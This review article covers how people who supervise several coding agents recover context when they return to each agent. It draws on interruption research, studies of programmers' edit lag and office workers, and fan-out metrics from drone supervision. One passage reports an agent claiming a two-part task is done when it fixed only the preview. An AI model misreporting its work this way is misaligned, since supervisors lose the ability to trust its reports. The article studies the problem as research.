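# Task resumption and context-switching costs for people supervising several software agents

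## What a supervisor of several agents does, and what returning to one involves

Software agents are programs built on a language model that carry out a multi-step task, such as changing code and running its tests, with little step-by-step direction. Many programmers now run several at once. Each agent works alone for minutes or hours while the programmer attends to another, and then the programmer has to return to it, work out what it has done and tell it what to do next. Psychologists studying interrupted tasks, researchers recording programmers at work and engineers designing controls for drone fleets have measured parts of that return, mostly before coding agents existed.

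Suppose a programmer who maintains a small company's billing code starts three agents at 10:00. The first is to fix a bug that sometimes makes discounted invoices a cent wrong, the second is to add a way to export invoices to a spreadsheet, and the third is to write tests for the invoice code, which has few. At 10:12 the export agent finishes, and the programmer starts reading its changes. At 10:15 the bug-fix agent stops to ask whether it should round each line of an invoice or only the total. The programmer is still reading the export code and doesn't see the question until 10:21. By then the programmer only vaguely remembers the details of the bug, and the bug-fix agent has already edited three files. The test-writing agent is still running, quite possibly writing tests that treat the wrong totals as correct.

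A session is one agent's continuous run on one task, with its own conversation, files and history. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling many agents at once, puts a session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), spread over dozens of calls to the model, each depending on the previous response.

The programmer here is a supervisor who assigns work to agents, answers their questions and judges their results. The idea comes from older research on autopilots and industrial robots. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) checked a classic account of that role by observing 19 experienced developers as they worked with coding agents on their own projects. It identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (giving follow-up instructions), fixing things by hand, and updating the files that guide later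 sessions. The classic account has no waiting stage, but the developers insisted on one because they often didn't watch the agent at all. One sometimes watched YouTube while waiting, and another planned and launched another round of work.

That idle time is the main reason to run agents in parallel. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 regular users, who most often ran three sessions and started the extra ones to fill the wait for a single agent. Whether the extra sessions help depends on what happens when they need attention. Gergely, in *New trend*, quotes the software engineer Simon Willison, who had doubted the practice because he could only review results so fast. Willison came to accept it for tasks he could start without much extra mental load, though he still reviewed only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework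 Flask, told Gergely that he now starts parallel agents less often because his mind can review only so much.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can keep running, and their terms also apply to software agents. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of simulated drones, describes two ways neglect time can end: an abrupt event, such as an engine failure, or a gradual decline in performance, as when a navigation system drifts. The bug-fix agent's question at 10:15 is an abrupt event. The test-writing agent may be drifting, which is harder to notice because there is no signal.

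Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a cul-de-sac. If judged by its speed towards the goal, it appears to be doing well. Similarly, a software agent that writes a test a minute looks productive even if each test is based on a wrong total. They also found that neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner.

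Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must attend to one agent before it can be left alone again. Cummings and Mitchell include the time to identify the problem, solve it and communicate the solution. Typing is a small part of that. Olsen and Goodrich thought that mental effort dominates in most settings, which makes interaction time hard to measure because an observer can't tell whether a person is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.

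Fan-out (FO) is the number of agents one person can keep working acceptably. In the simplest model it follows directly from the other two:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 is the agent that has the supervisor's attention, and NT/IT is the number of others that can run in the meantime. Suppose every agent works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 12/4 + 1 = 4. The supervisor gives each agent 4 minutes in turn and returns to the first just as its 12 minutes run out. Each agent takes a quarter of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor has no time for a fifth agent. If the interaction takes 6 minutes instead of 4, fan-out drops to 3.

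This arithmetic works only if the agents are alike and independent, they need help one at a time, and the supervisor notices immediately when one does. The billing example meets none of these conditions, because the sessions touch the same invoice code, the question arrives in the middle of a review, and the bug-fix agent sits idle for six minutes. Cummings and Mitchell therefore treat the formula as an ideal upper bound and add waiting times to get a more conservative bound.

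### The four steps of a return

At 10:21 the supervisor turns to the bug-fix session. They have to recall what the agent was asked to do, find out what has changed since, and judge those changes before giving the next instruction.

To recall a task, the supervisor has to remember the instructions given for it as well as its title. At ten o'clock, for example, the supervisor may have added that invoices already sent to customers must stay as they are, which affects the question about rounding. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, distinguish two questions people ask themselves when they return to their own work: "What was I doing?" and "What was I about to do?" Answering the first often answers the second. This helps less with an agent's work, because the agent has kept going and the last state the supervisor remembers may be several edits out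 of date.

A supervisor returning to an agent has to find out what changed. The fullest source is the run log, which records all the agent's messages, commands, file changes and results. There may also be a handoff note, a much shorter, structured document that lists the task's goal, state, decisions, open questions and next step for whoever picks it up. The supervisor can also read the changed code.

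A supervisor can't safely take an agent's word that it has finished. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, give the example of a person who asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep line breaks in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that the job is done, but it has fixed only the preview. A person who has forgotten that the request had two parts will probably accept the result.

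To judge the work, the supervisor compares it with the intention behind it. The developers Park and colleagues studied rarely did this in one pass. One looked at how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. When something was wrong, the developers sent the agent another instruction, or corrected it themselves if that was quicker.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose a strict standard for a successful return. The person must be able to state the original goal, explain what changed and give an appropriate next instruction. They wrote the standard for an experiment they have planned but not yet run, so no results support it yet. It is still sensible, because if speed were the only measure, a supervisor who wrongly answered "round each line" within five seconds would score well.

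Re-orientation time is the part of interaction time between turning to an agent and being ready to make the next decision about it. It includes recalling the request, finding out what changed and gaining whatever understanding the decision requires. Olsen and Goodrich describe something similar, context acquisition, which is the time a person needs to understand a robot's situation after switching to it from another. They distinguish this from choosing which robot to help, planning what that robot should do and turning the plan into commands. They think context acquisition is probably the largest single limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. This was their judgement as designers, and they reported no timings for it, but it is the reason to study the return separately from the rest of the interaction.

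In practice, re-orienting and judging overlap. A supervisor who opens the rounding function to see what the agent did may notice on the same line that it is wrong. One developer in Park and colleagues' study explained that a plan never captures everything he wants, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that he sees the guesses only when he reviews the result. He was therefore partly working out what he had asked for while judging what he got. Researchers timing re-orientation have to choose a visible act to mark its end, such as the first command or the first edit, and different choices will give different times for the same behaviour.

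What the supervisor rebuilds during the return is situation awareness, a term from research on pilots and other operators. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who published it in 1995. It has three levels:

- perceiving what is happening (the bug-fix session has stopped and is showing a question)
- understanding what it means (the agent can't finish, because the two ways of rounding give different totals)
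- anticipating what comes next (once the fix goes in, tests written against the old totals will fail)

A supervisor can easily have the lowest level for every session without having the higher levels for any. A row of status lights is enough to show which agents have stopped. The supervisor can find the last point on the list only by knowing about two sessions at once.

Poor situation awareness also causes a delay before the operator returns to an agent. Cummings and Mitchell count the time between the start of a problem and the operator noticing it as a separate delay, which they say can last from seconds to minutes. Overload or boredom can cause this delay.

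### Switching, resuming and rebuilding

People use "the cost of context switching" to mean at least three different quantities, each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

The smallest of these costs is the switch cost measured in laboratory psychology. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues describe the usual method in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*. Participants might have to say whether a digit is odd or even, then whether a letter is a vowel or a consonant, and the experimenter compares their responses on trials where the task has just changed with those where it has stayed the same. In one experiment in *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, people took an average of 742 milliseconds after a change and 705 after a repeat, a difference of 37 milliseconds. (That average combines two kinds of preceding trial, and the cost differed between them.)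 According to the review *Task switching* (2003), time to prepare reduces the cost but doesn't eliminate it. The effect is robust, but at 37 milliseconds per switch, a supervisor who changes sessions twenty times in a morning would lose less than a second to it.

Resuming a suspended task takes seconds. The standard measure is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton had 96 undergraduates plan missions for simulated tanks and interrupted each one thirty times with 30 to 45 seconds of classifying objects on a radar screen. The students took 3.8 seconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary clicks. They had been away for less than a minute, and the planning screen was unchanged except that the cursor had moved and the active window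 was deselected.

Rebuilding an understanding of complex work can take minutes. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber thought a measure in seconds would miss most of what happens to programmers, so they defined the edit lag, the time from the start of a work session to the first change to the code. A session is a programmer's stretch of activity in a code editor after a break of at least 15 minutes. They analysed about 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers. Among the sessions in which the programmer changed any code, the first change came within a minute in only 10%, and after more than half an hour in about 30%.

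Not all of that is recovery. The recordings don't show why a programmer had stopped, and Parnin and Rugaber suspected that many of the longest lags were debugging, which is productive work that comes before an edit. The measure also fits a supervisor imperfectly, since a supervisor's first decision is often an answer or an approval and may involve no edit. If the bug-fix agent's question needs only a choice between two ways of rounding, and the supervisor remembers the condition about old invoices, the return could take seconds. If the supervisor has to read three changed files before choosing, the task is much closer to what the programmers faced, except that the supervisor didn't write the changes.

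## How memory loses and recovers a suspended task

To answer the bug-fix agent's question at 10:21, the supervisor has to remember the condition about old invoices. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people forget such details and what helps them remember. Most of their evidence comes from volunteers who left a puzzle or computer exercise for between a few seconds and a minute, then returned to find it unchanged. A supervisor is often away for much longer, and the agent keeps working in the meantime, so applying the findings to supervising agents is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

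### Activation, interference and cues

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that a goal is an ordinary memory, with no special store to preserve it, and that people forget it for the same reasons they forget anything else. Many earlier theories of problem solving had instead treated a person's goals as a stack. A new goal went on top, and the one beneath stayed perfectly preserved until the person had achieved the new goal and returned to it.

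Every memory in the model has a level of activation, which represents how readily it comes to mind. When people ask themselves what they are doing, they get the most active goal, even if it is the wrong one. Apart from any help from the surroundings, a goal's activation depends on how much the person has used it and how old it is:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, T is the time in seconds since they formed the goal, and ln is the natural logarithm. Concentrating on a goal increases n quickly, so m rises. Once the person turns to something else, n stays the same but T keeps growing, so m falls, quickly at first and then more slowly.

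Suppose the supervisor decides to check that the bug-fix agent has left old invoices alone, and concentrates on that for a second and a half. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second, so n is 15 and m is ln(15/√1.5), or 2.51. Half a minute later the supervisor switches to the export session and spends the same time on a new goal, checking the date column. If neither goal comes to mind again, their activations are:

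| Seconds since starting on the first goal | Check old invoices | Check date column |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.51 | not yet formed |
| 31.5 | 0.98 | 2.51 |
| 61.5 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The older goal never catches up, because both have the same n and the older one always has the larger T. Altmann and Trafton concluded that people can reliably recover a suspended goal only with a cue, something they see or think of that they have already linked to the goal. Noticing the cue adds to the goal's activation. If seeing the rounding function added 0.5 (an invented figure) to the first goal's activation in the bottom row, it would rise to 1.15 and overtake that of the date column goal.

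An item on the screen can work as a cue only if the person linked it to the goal by having both in mind before leaving the task, and notices it again when they return. It also has to be fairly specific, because a cue linked to many goals does little to help the person recall any one of them.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move a large disc, people have to suspend that goal while they clear the smaller ones out of the way. Concentrating longer on a goal strengthens it but also makes it more likely to intrude later, when they no longer want it. People working on the puzzle formed a new goal about every seven seconds, and at that rate the model's best compromise was one to two seconds of concentration per goal. People took 2.4 seconds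 per goal on the moves that needed planning, which leaves some time for working out the next goal. This comparison is a fairly loose test of the model, and although the discs served as cues in the simulation, Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that people used them that way.

The model suggests that a supervisor will find similar goals harder to tell apart as the goals age. The gap in activation between two equally practised goals is half the logarithm of the ratio of their ages. For goals formed 40 and 45 minutes ago, the gap is only 0.06. Activation also fluctuates randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 at the setting Altmann and Trafton used, so without a cue either goal would be almost equally likely to come to mind. Trafton and colleagues warn that the equation fits behaviour reasonably well only up to a few tens of seconds. For longer periods, they point to a fuller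 version in which each use of a memory decays separately. That version gives the same small gap if all the uses came close together at the start. However, nobody in these experiments had to remember a goal for 40 minutes.

Good cues may also be scarce. All three billing sessions concern invoice code, so the name of a shared file could bring any of their goals to mind. Identical terminal windows wouldn't help either. A failing test that the supervisor looked at while describing the bug is a better cue, because it belongs to only one session.

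The supervisor also has to remember to go back at all. *A Task Interrupted Becomes A Prospective Task* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2003) treats an interrupted task as an intention that the person has to remember to carry out, with the end of the interruption as the cue. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) has since extended the memory-for-goals model to intentions of this kind. The end of an interruption works as a cue when only one task is waiting. When three sessions are waiting, finishing a review reminds the supervisor to return to one of them, but not which one.

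### Longer and harder interruptions

If goals decay, people should take longer to resume a task after a longer interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested this in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008). Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to set a show's start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and they had to follow an erratically moving aeroplane with the mouse. The researchers measured the resumption lag after each interruption.

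In the first experiment, 12 students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nobody interrupted them, and it took longer after longer interruptions. A second experiment, with usable data from 11 students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average lags closely followed a logarithmic curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(interruption in seconds)

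The time needed to resume a task works out at 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The increase began to level off once interruptions lasted somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Monk and colleagues think this is one reason earlier researchers found no effect of length when they tried interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes. Most of the decay had already happened by 30 seconds, and measures of overall performance are too coarse to detect a difference of a few tenths of a second.

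Monk and colleagues drew no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute. If the curve continued, an hour's absence would produce a lag of only 2.6 seconds, far less than the minutes that programmers often take to make their first edit. The students only had to remember which button came next in a routine they had practised, and the software put the cursor back where they had left it. Forgetting a single next step probably accounts for little of the time a supervisor takes to resume. More of that time is likely spent recalling everything else the supervisor had in mind, such as why the agent chose one approach and which files still looked doubtful.

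What a person does during an interruption also affects how quickly and accurately they resume the task. In a third experiment, with 36 students, one group saw a blank screen during each interruption, another followed the aeroplane, and a third listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lag before resuming was 1.32 seconds after the blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane and 1.79 after the letters. Each additional second of the letter task added about 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen. On returning, the letter group clicked the wrong button 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the blank-screen group.

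Monk and colleagues attribute the difference to rehearsal. People facing a blank screen can keep repeating the next step to themselves, while the letter task leaves them little capacity to do so. Even with a blank screen, though, the lag grew with the length of the interruption, so rehearsal did not completely prevent the loss. Decay is also hard to separate from interference, since a longer interruption gives other thoughts more time to interfere. Monk and colleagues accept that interference contributes, but they support decay by citing an earlier experiment in which people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, although more interruptions should have caused more interference.

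In *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (2015), Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn give a more specific account of what a demanding interruption displaces. They use "problem state" for the intermediate results a person holds partway through a task, such as the digit to carry in a long addition. In their account, people can hold only one problem state at a time. If the interrupting task also needs one, its problem state replaces the original, which the person has to retrieve or rebuild on returning. If only one of the tasks needs a problem state, people can switch between them without this extra step.

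The results for the letter task fit this account, because a student must remember the last letter to compare it with the next, whereas following an aeroplane requires no intermediate result. The results of Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also fit. They interrupted people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. People took longer to retrieve their goal after a complex interruption (adding two-digit numbers with carrying) than after a simple one (adding single digits). But these results fit the rehearsal explanation equally well, since a task that occupies the problem state also leaves less opportunity to rehearse.

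On either explanation, moving from one code review to another should be among the more disruptive switches a supervisor can make. While reading the export code, the supervisor may be keeping in mind that a date is still plain text at this point and that a later function has to convert it. To answer the rounding question, the supervisor has to work out two totals and compare them, which would push the date out of mind. Approving a routine request to run the tests requires almost no intermediate results, so the supervisor might still remember the details of the review afterward.

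### Returning to the wrong step

People can also resume a task quickly but in the wrong place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat seven short steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. For example, U meant judging whether a character was underlined or italic, and N meant judging whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. The display didn't show which step came next, so the students had to remember. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a short code into it before continuing.

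For 200 of the students, the code had four characters and the interruption lasted 4.4 seconds on average. They chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately after an interruption, compared with 1.8% on the steps after that. The other 100 typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and they chose the wrong step 4.3% of the time immediately afterwards, compared with 2.0% on later steps. The first group took 3.04 seconds over the first step after an interruption instead of 2.73. The second group did not slow detectably and gave little sign of having lost their place. Neither group made more mistakes in the judgements themselves.

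Decay alone can't explain this, because the 2.8-second interruption took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step normally adds activation to the next, and that an interruption stops this. In their account, people made errors without slowing down because speed depends on how active the most active step is, even if it is the wrong one, while accuracy depends on how much more active the correct step is than the others. When all seven steps are fresh in memory, people answer quickly but may choose the wrong step.

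The wrong steps were usually close to the right one. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. A supervisor who checks each of several sessions by reading the changes, running the tests and trying the feature could make similar mistakes. They might skip the tests for the export session because they remember running tests a few minutes earlier, when those were for the bug fix. Measuring how long they took to resume would not reveal the mistake.

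Most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, in which people resumed more slowly but made no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues think this may be because many of those tasks had more informative displays, which people could take the time to use to work out where they were. A supervisor can usually do the same by scrolling back through the session, but will do so only if they doubt their memory.

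Interruptions can also keep affecting performance after people resume, as Monk found in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*. The resumption lag can therefore understate the cost in some tasks, even without counting errors. In the UNRAVEL task, by contrast, the extra errors appeared only on the first step.

### Choosing when and how to leave

People have to link a cue to a goal before they leave it, so the last few seconds before a switch could affect how easily they resume the task. The interruption lag is the time between a signal that an interruption is coming and the start of the interrupting task, like the time a phone rings before someone answers it. Trafton and colleagues studied it with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who did the same kind of tank planning as the undergraduates described earlier. Eight saw a pair of eyes flash on the screen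 and then had eight seconds, with the mouse and keyboard frozen, before they switched to a radar task for about half a minute. The other nine went straight to the radar task.

Participants talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could hear them preparing for interruptions. Nobody had told them to prepare, but those who got a warning did so for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who got none. In 62% of the preparatory remarks, people planned what to do next, as when one decided to reduce a tank's load "when I come back". In the rest, they rehearsed the current state of the task, such as the distance to a target. Most of the remarks (79%) referred to something visible on the screen. This fits the idea that people rely on cues in their surroundings, although the experiment didn't vary the cues.

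In the first of three 20-minute blocks, people with a warning resumed about four seconds sooner than those without one. In the second and third blocks there was no reliable difference, because those without a warning had become faster with practice. An eight-second warning isn't worthwhile if it saves four seconds at best. Trafton and colleagues thought one or two seconds would work as well, which follows from their model, but they didn't test it. In pilot trials they used a countdown timer as the warning, but people seemed to watch it instead of preparing.

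A supervisor who decides when to switch can take those one or two seconds. Before leaving the bug-fix session, they might look at the failing test and think, "when I come back, check the March invoices". A notification that immediately opens another session leaves no time for this. It is less clear how much the preparation would help after half an hour. A written note would still be there, but the agent may already have dealt with the March invoices or made the check irrelevant.

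How easily people resume a task may also depend on when they stopped. Office workers tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption. This makes sense under both accounts of memory, because at the end of a subtask there are few intermediate results to lose and the next step is often obvious from the state of the work.

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), compared good and bad moments to interrupt people. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one part ended and the next began. The breaks that most people agreed on became the good moments, and the bad ones fell in the middle of an action. Then 16 students corrected documents, summarised short films and searched for publications. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and sent a full-screen news item at a good, bad or random moment, or not at all. The students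 had to choose a headline for the item before going back to work.

Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the interruption came at a bad moment than at a good one. The timing had no significant effect on the resumption lag, but the software logged events only to the nearest second, so it would have missed differences as small as those in the video-recorder experiments. The study therefore suggests that interruptions at breakpoints are less unpleasant, but leaves open whether people recover from them faster. Some of the annoyance probably had little to do with memory, because in the film task the bad moment was during the film and the news item covered the picture.

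Agents add a further difficulty because they and the supervisor reach breakpoints at different times. An agent usually stops when it has finished something or needs an answer, and the supervisor may then be halfway through reviewing another agent's work, as happened at 10:15. Even if the supervisor had seen the rounding question straight away, it could still have made sense to finish reading the current function first, leaving the bug-fix agent idle for another minute. Waiting for the end of a twenty-minute review would be harder to justify, so the end of a function or file may be the most practical place to stop.

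## How long programmers and office workers take to resume

Laboratory volunteers resume an interrupted task within seconds. At work, programmers often take several minutes to make their first edit after a break, and office workers may not return to an interrupted task for half an hour. Researchers used different start and end points for these measurements, and much of the time they recorded has little to do with re-orientation.

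### What programmers do before their first edit

Parnin and Rugaber's recordings from 2005 cover 73 volunteer programmers using the code editor Eclipse and 12 developers at a single company using another editor, Visual Studio. Logging software captured about 4.5 million actions. Because 98% of them came less than a minute apart, a cutoff shorter than the 15 minutes used to separate sessions would probably have given much the same result.

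A gap in the log isn't always a break from the task, because the software recorded only activity in the code editor. A programmer who spent twenty minutes searching the web for an example would appear to have stopped work and come back.

Of the 9,899 sessions, 7,492 lasted at least a minute, and 5,175 of those contained an edit. The shares reported earlier (10% with an edit within a minute, about 30% with none for over half an hour) describe only these 5,175. Edit lag can't be measured for the other 2,317, though some may have consisted largely of re-orientation. Parnin and Rugaber noticed short sessions early in the day in which programmers looked around the code for a few minutes and changed nothing. They presumed that these programmers were warming up for a long productive session later.

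In the Visual Studio logs, the company's developers edited code in 1,213 sessions. In 209 of these (17%), their first edit was in the method they had edited last (a method is a named block of code that does one job). They looked at other code before making that edit in 118 of the 209 sessions. In the other 91, about 7% of all sessions with an edit, they carried on where they had stopped. Developers visited an average of seven methods or classes (groups of related methods) before making a change.

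Developers who went back to the same method started editing sooner:

| Time to first edit | Sessions that continued the last-edited method | Sessions that began with visits to other code |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | 8% | 19% |

The median is between one and five minutes for the first group and between five and fifteen for the second. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that in the quickest sessions, seeing the method again was enough to remind the developer what to do. Those developers may also have had simpler work left. Both figures in the top row are well above the 10% for all 85 programmers, so the Eclipse volunteers must have had fewer quick starts. Part of that difference may come from the logging, since the two tools recorded edits and navigation differently.

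To recover context, programmers in the Eclipse recordings also consulted the code's revision history before the first edit in 4% of sessions, a list of tasks or bugs in 9%, and the editor's list of errors and warnings in 9%. In three-quarters of the sessions where they opened either list, the edit lag was more than half an hour. Parnin and Rugaber think these programmers may have been planning, or dealing with errors that took a long time to fix, so the lists probably didn't cause the delay.

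An extended version of the study in 2011 added a survey of 414 programmers. Parnin's *Programmer Interrupted* reports that programmers leave themselves sticky notes, emails and "TODO" comments in the code. Some deliberately leave an error that stops the program from compiling, so they can't overlook the unfinished part. This also makes it hard to work on anything else in the same code, which would be a serious drawback with three agents running. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and DeLine, 2010) also found that programmers rely heavily on notes.

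Few people recorded small steps in a formal task list. In October 2008, 10,311 Eclipse users viewed a task list, but only 101 created a task of their own and 11 created a subtask. Programmers considered a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the code, a last resort for recovering their place because it was cumbersome to review. A supervisor returning to an agent may still have to read one, because it shows exactly what the agent changed.

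### What edit lag includes besides re-orientation

Before the first edit, a programmer may be trying to remember an old task or reading for a new one. Suppose the billing programmer finishes the export feature on Monday evening and starts on sales tax on Tuesday morning. If they read the relevant code for 25 minutes before changing it, the edit lag is 25 minutes, even though they had no suspended task to resume.

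Parnin and Rugaber couldn't separate these cases, so they treat their figures as an upper bound on how long resuming takes. Debugging also inflates the figures.

Edit lag can also miss some re-orientation. A programmer may reread a notebook before touching the editor, and so before timing starts, or end the timing too early by correcting a spelling mistake while still looking around. These omissions are probably small compared with the time spent reading for new tasks, but this can't be confirmed from the logs.

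Parnin later summarised the result as 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption. He doesn't say what kind of average this is, and the times varied widely. At the company, 41% of the sessions that began with visits to other code had an edit within five minutes, while 19% took more than half an hour. He also applies the 10% figure to programmers interrupted while editing a method. In the original paper, the 10% covers every session with an edit, and the share for programmers who continued the same method is 35%.

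The 15 minutes that programmers often quote for getting back into their work comes from a separate source. Van Solingen and colleagues interviewed programmers in the 1990s and arrived at a similar number, so it is people's own estimate of their recovery time.

### How office workers return to their tasks

Office workers also find it harder to return to an interrupted task than to start something else. For *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions*, Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite (2004) asked 11 people, including a stockbroker, a boat salesman and a software developer, to record every change of task in a spreadsheet for a week. Each person decided what counted as a task. The researchers left out one person who never juggled more than two tasks in a day. The other ten averaged 50 switches over the week and found most of them easy, with a mean difficulty of 1.4 on a scale from 1 to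 3. They rated switches back to an interrupted task significantly harder than the rest.

Those tasks lasted 120 minutes on average, compared with 45 for the others, and involved more documents (2.5 against 1.6). *Programmer Interrupted* cites the study for the claim that interrupted tasks take twice as long and contain twice as many errors. The diaries support neither part of that claim. The 120 and 45 minutes are the total lengths of different tasks, and Czerwinski and colleagues point out that a longer task leaves more time for interruptions. They didn't count errors. Their study is decent evidence that people find large, complicated tasks harder to resume, but it doesn't show how many minutes resuming takes.

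For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris shadowed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for three days each. They used a stopwatch to record, to the second, when each person opened a document, took a call or started a conversation, and then grouped these events into projects. Interruptions ended 57% of the stretches of work on a project. People resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

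During that interval, they worked on an average of 2.26 other projects. A stretch of work on one project lasted about 11 minutes, so 2.26 stretches would take about 25 minutes. This suggests that other activities took up nearly all of the interval, though the calculation is rough because the 11 minutes leaves out personal breaks and general administration. The interval also ends when the person returns to the project, so it doesn't include the time they then spend re-orienting.

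The average is also a poor guide to a typical return. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, so a minority of very long absences must have pulled the average up. People who resumed without an obvious prompt took 21 minutes on average. In the 10% of cases where a call, a visitor or a neighbour's remark reminded them of the work, they took an average of 62 minutes.

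For a supervisor, this interval corresponds to the time an agent spends waiting. If the bug-fix agent asks its question at 10:15 and the supervisor opens the session at 10:40, the 25 minutes do not include the time the supervisor then needs to understand the question. Mark and colleagues reported no timings for that step, but the office workers did describe it. One said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again.

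### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

Gloria Mark, one of the researchers who did the shadowing, told Gallup in an interview that the 36 people her team followed resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. She said that they usually did about two other tasks first, and that the delay "is not so long". Articles about productivity often warn that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption.

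*Managing currents of work* (González and Mark, 2005) reports on 36 information workers at two companies. They may be the same 36 people, although Mark doesn't name the paper in the interview. That would explain why the figure differs from the 25 minutes and 26 seconds for 24 people at one company. Both figures measure the time until people went back to the work.

Some later accounts describe the time people take to return to interrupted work as the time they take to regain focus. UC Irvine's summary of a *Quartz* article (2016) correctly gave 23 minutes and 15 seconds as the time "to return to their work", with two tasks in between. UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article instead gave over 23 minutes as the time to "fully regain focus". A KSL NewsRadio reporter wrote that people take about 25 minutes to refocus, then quoted Mark giving 25 minutes and 26 seconds as the time before people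 go back to the original project.

Some people also attribute the claim to the wrong study. In *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023), a writer for NZ Skeptics looked for the evidence, found many websites repeating the number, and criticised a later paper as its source. That paper, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), reports a laboratory experiment that didn't measure recovery time. It does contain a similar figure, 22.77 minutes, but that is how long people took to answer a batch of emails without interruption.

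### Working faster after interruptions

In the email experiment, people unexpectedly did the work faster when they were interrupted. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them every two minutes, asking about staffing in one batch and about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party, in the other. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people took 20.3 minutes with staffing questions, 20.6 with unrelated questions and 22.8 without interruptions.

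People worked faster in the interrupted batches but reported more stress, rating it 9.5 and 9.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 in the quiet batch. They also reported more frustration and effort. Mark, Gudith and Klocke think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. The emails people wrote when interrupted were also 4% to 7% shorter.

Re-orientation may still have taken time. Mark, Gudith and Klocke point out that people may have been slow just after each interruption and then worked fast enough to make up for it, and the researchers didn't time those moments separately. Participants also had little context to rebuild, since an email took less than two minutes on average and a fact sheet supplied the answers. A supervisor reading a change that spans three files has to keep much more in mind.

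The finding that quality didn't suffer is also limited, because the researchers counted spelling mistakes, typing errors and polite phrases but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A supervisor who hurries through an agent's question to get back to a review could spell every word correctly and still tell the agent to round the wrong number.

### Recovery after email and message alerts

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, tried to distinguish between the time people spend away from a task and the time they need to settle back into it. They installed logging software on the computers of 27 colleagues at Microsoft, including developers, researchers and managers. For two weeks, the software recorded which windows the participants used, some of their typing, and every alert from their email and messaging programs.

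Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds to return to any of the programs they had left after switching to an email alert, and 8 minutes after switching to a message alert. They also timed what they called the resumption phase, which began when people showed signs of going back, such as closing the email window, and ended once they had spent more than 15 seconds in the program they had suspended. This phase averaged about 16 minutes after email alerts and 11 to 12 minutes after message alerts.

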